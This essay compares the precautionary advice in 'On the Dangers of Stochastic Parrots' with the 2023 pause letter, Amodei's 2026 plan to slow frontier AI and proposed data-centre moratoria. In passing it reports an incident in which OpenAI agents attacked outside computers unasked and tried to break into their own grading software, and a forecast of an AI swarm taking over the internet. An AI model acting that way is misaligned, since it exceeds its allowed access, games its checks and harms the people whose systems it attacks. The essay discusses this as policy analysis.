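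Sandin also advises anyone who proposes a precaution to state exactly which outcome it is meant to prevent, which Bender and colleagues did only in part. Documentation helps to trace prejudice and leaks but doesn't save electricity, while a smaller model memorises less but does little to stop propaganda. A precaution against one harm can also make another worse. When Google tried to keep obscenity out of C4, it also removed a large share of the text in African American English.

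### Who has to prove what

The Wingspread Statement puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends a rule of this kind. Under Sachs's version, regulation applies by default to anything that poses a serious threat, even if the science is uncertain, and whoever wants to go ahead has to show why the regulation should not apply. American drug companies already work under such a rule, because they need approval before they can sell a new medicine.

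Chemical companies did not have to show that their products were safe. Under a 1976 law, as it stood when Sachs was writing, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The law required no routine testing, and he reports that basic toxicity data were missing for most of the chemicals in toys, cookware and cosmetics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how a company that has to show its product is safe will gather information about it, while one whose product is presumed safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to know.

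Language models in 2021 were in much the same position as those chemicals. Laboratories had the data and the training records, so critics had to guess. Strubell's team overestimated the emissions of Google's architecture search partly because Google had not published its chips' power use. Google could have produced the right number far more easily than outsiders could.

Bender and colleagues wanted the builders to take over some of this work by measuring, documenting and consulting, but did not ask them to prove anything to anyone else. The same laboratory would investigate the risks, decide whether the benefits outweighed them, and profit from going ahead. When asked in the 2022 interview how a developer could know that a system had enough local input to expand ethically, Bender asked in return whose responsibility the testing should be.

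The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which the two sides share the burden of proof. Opponents have to give some evidence that an activity could do serious harm, and proponents have to supply information about it before they get approval. This fairly well describes what Bender and colleagues had in mind, except that no approval process existed. A reversed burden can still be met, since proponents would have to show safety only to an agreed standard, not with certainty.

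### The people whom caution harms

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that it gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. He says caution can hurt people by depriving them of benefits or by replacing one danger with another. Slow drug approval, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. He thinks people overlook these effects partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size.

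He accepts weak versions, which he calls sensible and even truisms, so his objection does not apply to most of the paper's advice. A pre-mortem delays a project a little and deprives almost no one of anything. But if the whole field backed off from larger models, people would go without whatever those models might have done for them. Newspapers could report on the Palestinian man's arrest, but nobody can name these people, who might include speakers of less common languages who rely on machine translation.

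Sandin and colleagues defend precaution by arguing that it increases risk only when people look at a decision too narrowly, and that other decision rules have the same problem. Sachs adds that even a strong precautionary rule can allow an activity if its proponents show that the benefits outweigh the costs. Both arguments are reasonable, but they require someone to count the benefits of larger models, which Bender and colleagues mostly did not do.

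The exception is automatic captioning for deaf people, where the critics suggest looking for other methods or, if large models prove essential, keeping them for that purpose. They add that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones, and that some Deaf communities prefer human captions together with sign language interpretation. They also note that many languages lack the terabytes of text that a large model needs.

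The suggestion about other methods is weak because it doesn't account for delay. If researchers find an equally good method five years later, deaf people will have gone without better captions for five years. Critics could also make the same suggestion about any technology, since another method might always turn up.

Separating the uses is more promising, but difficult in practice. Transcription software can use a model's probabilities to choose between sentences, and anyone else can use them to write new ones. Any restriction therefore has to apply to who gets access to the model and what they do with it. Bender and colleagues ask whether developers could watermark generated text by building in a pattern that other software can detect. This may work if a company keeps the model on its own computers, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can usually generate text without the watermark.

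Philosophers have also asked when it is reasonable to give up benefits altogether for the sake of safety. Under one rule, maximin, people choose the option with the best worst case. In the encyclopedia's example, one option is worth 7 in one situation and 6 in another, while a second option is worth 15 and 5 in those same situations. Someone following maximin chooses the first option because its worst result is 6 rather than 5, and so passes up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

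Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face a realistic prospect of unacceptable outcomes from the other options. The case against larger models in 2021 did not meet these conditions. Many people cared about the possible gains, and most of the harms, though serious for those who suffered them, were of kinds that societies accept and try to reduce in other industries. These harms are good reasons to set conditions on building large models, but they do not justify a halt.

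### BLOOM

Volunteers in BigScience, a year-long research workshop, soon built a very large model under similar conditions. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated the workshop, which had several hundred participants and funding from the French government. In July 2022 BigScience released BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, two of the four people named on the Stochastic Parrots paper, co-wrote the papers on BLOOM and its training data.

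The training data, a corpus called ROOTS, contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% came from sources that participants had picked by hand and documented, though they did not document each text. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages, which speakers of the languages helped filter. The languages included Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba, but not Dhivehi, and some of the African languages made up only a tiny part of the text.

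BigScience trained the model between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Sasha Luccioni and two co-authors calculated the emissions from the training records:

| Source of emissions | Tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the chips during training | 24.7 |
| Electricity for idle equipment and the rest of the computing centre | 14.6 |
| Manufacture of the equipment | 11.2 |
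| Total | 50.5 |

The estimate of 552 tonnes for GPT-3 covers only electricity, and the comparable figure for BLOOM is about 39 tonnes, one-fourteenth as much. BLOOM used roughly half as much electricity as GPT-3, but most of the saving came from the French grid, which relies mainly on nuclear power and emitted 0.057 kg per kilowatt-hour, compared with the American average of 0.429. A developer could therefore cut emissions more by choosing where to train a model than by making it somewhat smaller.

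BigScience let anyone download the model under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Developers used it in two chatbots, BLOOMChat and HuggingChat, because it could handle many languages. It was less impressive in English and scored below GPT-3 in a broad comparison that Stanford researchers published later that year.

BLOOM shows that a model as large as GPT-3 can have a training corpus with documented sources and a published account of its carbon emissions. BigScience did this in about a year without a large company's budget, though it had free use of a supercomputer and a great deal of unpaid expert work. A large company would have to pay for that work but could afford to.

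The BLOOM project is weaker evidence that careful selection can keep up with the amount of text later models use. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 3.5 trillion, almost ten times as many. Hand-picked sources would probably have run short, especially in the smaller languages, and the share of web text would have risen. The nonprofit developer of OLMo 3 has since published trillions of tokens of training data, so openness at that scale is possible, but most of that text comes from the web.

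BLOOM also fits some of the recommendations better than others. It is a general-purpose text generator that developers put into chatbots, the kind of work Bender and colleagues had called a bright line. It was also one more very large model. Two of the paper's authors helped build it, so those two at least seem to have objected more to how companies were making large models than to large models as such.

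### What the large companies did

In her January 2022 interview, Bender said that big tech had produced "more and bigger" models since the paper, and that she had seen no great change in what funders supported. She had not expected to change the industry's course immediately. At best, she said, she hoped people would stop treating ever larger models as inevitable and feel free to discuss other directions.

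Companies most readily accepted the advice that cost them little or saved them money. They bought more efficient chips and data centres, which lowered the cost of each computation. Many also published model cards, as OpenAI had already done for GPT-3. They did not limit their datasets to what they could document, and most still keep their training data secret.

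## How it compares with later calls to pause frontier training

Two years after the Stochastic Parrots paper, people with different worries asked AI laboratories to pause frontier training, which means training models at least as capable as any yet built. They listed the paper first in their references, but three of its authors publicly criticised the request.

### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks.

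The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. The rules were supposed to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

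The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, whether they should automate all jobs or build minds that might eventually replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. They argued that nobody should develop powerful AI without being confident that its effects will be good and its risks manageable, and that developers need more confidence when the possible effects are larger. OpenAI had recently written that laboratories might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signatories replied that the time had come.

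By early May 2023 the letter had more than 27,000 signatures, but no leading laboratory paused. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Gary Marcus also signed, although he has long doubted that language models can do what their makers hope, so people can evidently have a low opinion of these models and still want companies to stop enlarging them.

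### Why the paper's authors rejected it

The institute cited the paper and eleven other works to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could do society great harm. The others include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a report on whether AI might seek power. Bender and colleagues had also described risks, but they thought these came from people mistaking a model's fluent text for intelligence. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Elon Musk's AI letter is a 'hot mess' of hype, say critics* (2023), critics accused the signatories of misrepresenting an academic paper.

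Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone claims their support only for one sentence, not for the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but it does not help him here, because that sentence contains the description of AI that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" disputes.

Reuters reported their other objections in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefit the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", and Gebru criticised the letter on Twitter. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, though Tegmark said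 Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, also complained about the use of her work, but her position was between the two camps. She had argued that AI already in use could influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. In her view, a system can make a catastrophe more likely without anything like human intelligence, so the choice between addressing present harms and existential risks is partly false.

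Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, had a more practical complaint. She said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market, creative workers would lose their jobs, and companies were exaggerating what their products could do.

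### The institute's reply

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on 31 March 2023 in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*. Its staff called present harms "deeply concerning" and listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage. This list overlaps heavily with the concerns of 2021. They saw no need to choose between these harms and the larger risks, and mentioned their support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI.

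They answered Mitchell's question about the threshold by saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to runs above some amount. This is more precise than "powerful", though a fixed limit on computation goes out of date. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so outsiders could not have checked whether another laboratory's run used more than GPT-4's. A verifiable pause would therefore have required the kind of disclosure that Mitchell and her co-authors had wanted for other reasons.

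The institute's answer to the charge of hype assumed that AI able to match the best people at almost any task was possible and might come sooner than many expected. The institute admitted that this could be wrong, but thought the consequences too serious to ignore if it was right. After the mathematical results of 2026, the assumption looks much more plausible than it did to the institute's critics in 2023.

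The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on rules for continuing the research. Most of those biologists worked in universities, though, and had far less money at stake than AI companies do. The institute believed the companies also wanted a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on.

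### From a pause to a slower pace

In May 2023, several company leaders signed a warning that did not commit them to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

The Future of Life Institute made a stricter demand in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

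Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no time limit and does not mention a particular model. A laboratory could keep training larger models as long as they fell short of superintelligence. This restriction would be hard to enforce, because nobody has an established way to predict which training run will produce superintelligence.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

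Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

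Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

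He expected the third step to be the hardest and divided it into levels. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thought countries could most easily agree to ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for AI that improves itself to be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

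Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so he thought studying them would reveal little about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He asked what the laboratories would have done with the extra time. The critics of 2021 could have answered that companies could begin documenting the sources of their training text, which took BigScience about a year for BLOOM. This would have done a good deal to address the risks that concerned the critics, though little about those Amodei had in mind.

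Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman later said that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). So did David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. He argued that China would catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that favoured them.

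On 29 September Trump hosted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House. The companies signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. No law enforces the accord, but Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

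Amodei called the accord "a start". Two months after his first essay, he outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause, and in September he was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

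### The two kinds of caution side by side

Amodei rejects a pause, so treating everyone who wants less haste as one movement is misleading. His plan therefore has its own column in the table.

| | Stochastic Parrots paper, 2021 | Pause letter, 2023 | Amodei's plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Emissions, prejudice, deception, leaks of personal data | Propaganda, mass unemployment, loss of human control | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption |
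| Evidence at the time | Experiments on existing models, energy estimates, some forecasts | GPT-4's abilities, arguments about future systems | Attacks by AI agents, faster progress, forecasts from both |
| What triggers restraint | A plan to build a dataset or a larger model | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Abilities that grow faster than safety work |
| What is restrained | Collecting text that nobody can afford to document | Training runs above the threshold | The rate of progress |
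| Who must show what | Developers investigate costs and harms, but need not convince anyone else | Developers and outside experts establish safety beyond reasonable doubt | Developers make models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it |
| What ends the restraint | Documentation, within the budget for it | At least six months, and agreed safety rules | Enough progress on safety, with no date or test |
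| Trust in companies | Little, though researchers keep the decision | Little, so governments step in if companies refuse | Some, with evaluators inside and laws to follow |

The two cases differ most in their evidence. Experiments had already measured several of the harms listed in 2021. The 2023 signatories feared something far worse but relied mainly on arguments about systems that nobody had built. The attack on Hugging Face has since given people with such fears a real incident to cite, but a takeover of the internet is still a forecast.

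A rule that guards against the worst case suits fears of extinction better than it suited the 2021 case against larger models. Nearly everyone finds extinction unacceptable, and experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause it. But Stephen Gardiner defends such a rule only for people who care little about what they would gain by going ahead, and many care a lot. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone with those hopes may accept a delay of a year or two but still reject a ban.

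The dispute over trust has changed since 2021, when critics could only urge companies to investigate themselves. Amodei would put outside evaluators in the companies' offices, and he compares them to the supervisors whom governments place in some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that those supervisors have power only because the law requires banks to admit them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what its staff earn for similar work, and that they would not be independent if the company's investors paid them well. The problem reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

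Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The November essay partly meets this objection because it calls for legislation, but one of the companies is drafting the outline, which casts doubt on their independence. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission use its existing powers more aggressively and make companies liable for harm, which is close to what Myers West wanted in 2023.

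### Common ground

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and the letter call for some of the same measures. The paper asks whether developers could watermark generated text, and the letter calls for watermarks and other ways to tell real content from synthetic. Both also want developers to do more checking in advance. The letter adds a system of audits and certificates, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Liability would also help address the paper's complaint that nobody is accountable for machine-written text.

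Even some of the language is similar. In 2021, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called for the field to back off from "the path of ever larger LMs", and the 2023 signatories called for stepping back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". The signatories also wrote that companies' unelected leaders must not make such decisions alone, a point Gebru was unlikely to dispute after her experience at Google.

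Some of these measures are useful whichever danger a person fears more. An auditor with a good record of a model's training data can search it for slurs or for instructions on making a nerve agent. If a company reports how much computing it used, others can estimate the emissions or judge how close a new model is to the frontier. The groups disagree about what should happen after the checks.

### A small model used in hiring

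Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications using a model with 110 million parameters, about as many as the smaller version of BERT. The model's developer trained it on old applications from several employers and kept no record of which ones. The model gives lower marks to people who write in African American English.

Under the recommendations of 2021, the developer should not have collected those applications without the means to document them. It should also have asked applicants, who are affected when recruiters use the software, what could go wrong. If it had discovered the bias and been unable to remove it, weighing the harm against the benefit would have given it a strong reason to drop the product, but nobody would have had the power under the recommendations to make it do so.

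This model is tiny next to GPT-4, so it would fall outside the 2023 pause, the ban on superintelligence and Amodei's limits on frontier models. Yet it could do considerable harm. If the software screened 50,000 people a year, 4,000 of them wrote in the dialect, and it wrongly rejected an extra 5% of those, 200 people a year would lose the chance of an interview because of how they write. The signatories' separate proposal on liability might help these people if they found out what had happened.

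### A frontier model with dangerous abilities

Suppose a laboratory has trained the most capable model yet. It has documented its data thoroughly and runs its computers entirely on new wind and solar power. Audits find little bias in the model, but it can break into well-defended computer networks and do most of the work of designing its successor.

Most of the 2021 objections have little force here, since the emissions are low, the data are documented, and the benefits may be large. Bender and colleagues also recommended that developers imagine how a project could fail and study dual use, and both recommendations still apply. A team that followed them honestly would have put a cyberattack near the top of its list of risks. But the paper has no rule for what to do if the danger remains after attempts to reduce it, so the laboratory could follow all the advice and still release the model.

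The signatories of the 2023 letter would have stopped the training run at the outset, because the model is more powerful than GPT-4, and required proof of safety before it resumed. Amodei would let training continue more slowly, with evaluators checking the safeguards and a limit on how much the model could direct its own improvement. Neither position would change if the run used clean power and kept good records.

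The paper's "bright line" could change the verdict. It applies to software that "aim[s] to believably mimic humans", which the authors thought brought a risk of extreme harm. Willison (2023) posted the passage on his blog the day after GPT-4's release. If the laboratory's model broke into networks by impersonating an employee on the telephone, the passage would cover it. The laboratory would then have to understand the consequences before continuing, and on a strict reading it would have to stop if it could not.

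The bright line would not apply to a model that found flaws in software without pretending to be anyone. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" drew the line at deception because that was the danger its authors saw in fluent text. A developer could therefore follow the passage to the letter and still build a model that was very good at hacking, as long as it did not sound human. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, did not need to pass for people to attack computers.

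The 2021 advice applies to large harms as well as small ones. In its reply to critics, the Future of Life Institute mentions a drug-design model that researchers showed in 2022 could also design new chemical weapons. The model was specialised and far smaller than GPT-4, so a pause on training systems above GPT-4's level would not have covered it. The kind of dual-use review that Bender and colleagues recommended might well have identified the danger.

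### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harm

In 2026, Gebru went further than her original objections to the letter. According to NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026), published the day before Amodei's first essay, she argues that stories about extinction can draw attention away from present harms and from the people accountable for them. She says responsibility stays with humans, just as someone investigating a collapsed bridge looks for the builders' mistakes and doesn't ask what the bridge wanted.

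The events at OpenAI give this argument some support. Amodei described the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective, which puts the blame on them. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Readers who know only Amodei's account may worry about rogue machines without asking why managers ignored their staff.

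But a warning about extinction need not excuse anyone. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and this makes them more responsible for the outcome. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice.

In a November interview, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked Gebru how such warnings had come to dominate the news. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He answered that it would not kill every human, but AI could. She thinks such talk carries a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they do not. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been emphasising the danger more as they prepared to go public and sought defence contracts.

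Warnings have not obviously hurt business. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and also described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. But companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so a prospectus is weak evidence that the warnings are marketing. Gebru also said that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares, and OpenAI has postponed its share sale, citing safety. If selling shares and declining to sell them both count as signs of the same motive, neither is good evidence for it.

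Bender made a related argument to the BBC in May 2026. She described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and said they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Hanna and Bender had argued in Scientific American in 2023 that research and policy should focus on preventing people from using the technology to hurt others, citing heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families as an example. AI agents have broken into real companies' systems and proved famous theorems, so the claim that the power is unsubstantiated is now hard to defend, but the warnings could draw attention away from other harms even if the power is real.

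In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from immediate harms. In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate effects, or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the idea that when the public worries more about one risk, it worries less about another. The experiments did not test whether such warnings distract legislators and journalists, who have limited time to divide between issues.

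The warnings of September 2026 made some American politicians keener to regulate. Berkowitz reports that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the threat. They could still be distracted when they decide what to put in a bill. Amodei's five principles are for frontier models, and a law based on them alone would do nothing for the applicants whom the hiring software rejected. The Future of Life Institute, however, has also worked on harms other than extinction. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies on harm from AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. The project includes training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm.

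The two concerns therefore compete in some areas but not in others. Nobody has shown that warnings about extinction prevented a particular law or investigation that would have helped the victims of present harms. This would be hard to show, because it requires knowing what politicians would otherwise have done.

### Proposals to stop building data centres

Some campaigners want a halt for reasons much closer to those of 2021. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, citing rising electricity bills, water use and emissions. Sanders called for a moratorium the same month. He was also concerned about jobs and a few very rich people controlling the technology, and wanted to give democracy time to catch up. Early in 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, introduced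 bills for temporary halts.

People can oppose data centres without agreeing about what AI can do. A family near a planned gas-fired plant can oppose it without any view on superintelligence, and someone who fears superintelligence may welcome anything that slows the supply of computing power. Sanders appeals to both groups. Gebru, who is dismissive of talk about superintelligence, told Duran that these data centres are not really necessary. Berkowitz says their unpopularity was one of the pressures that led company leaders to endorse a slower pace.

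A moratorium on building would be easier to verify than a pause in training, because an inspector can see a construction site but not a training run. It is also a cruder measure, because it would do nothing about the hiring model, which could run on a single existing server, but could block a data centre for hospital records. It could also block the frontier model on clean power if the laboratory needed a new building. Companies could still shift computers they already own from serving customers to training.

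A halt to building data centres would address the environmental case more directly than a limit on model size, since most of the growth in electricity use now comes from the number of data centres and how much people use them. Some of the local complaints have narrower remedies. Regulators can make a developer pay for the new lines and power stations it needs, so that its neighbours' bills do not rise, and can refuse permits for gas turbines. Neither measure would prevent the emissions from electricity that a data centre draws from an existing coal-fired grid. A state moratorium might not either, if the developer moved the project to a state with dirtier power.
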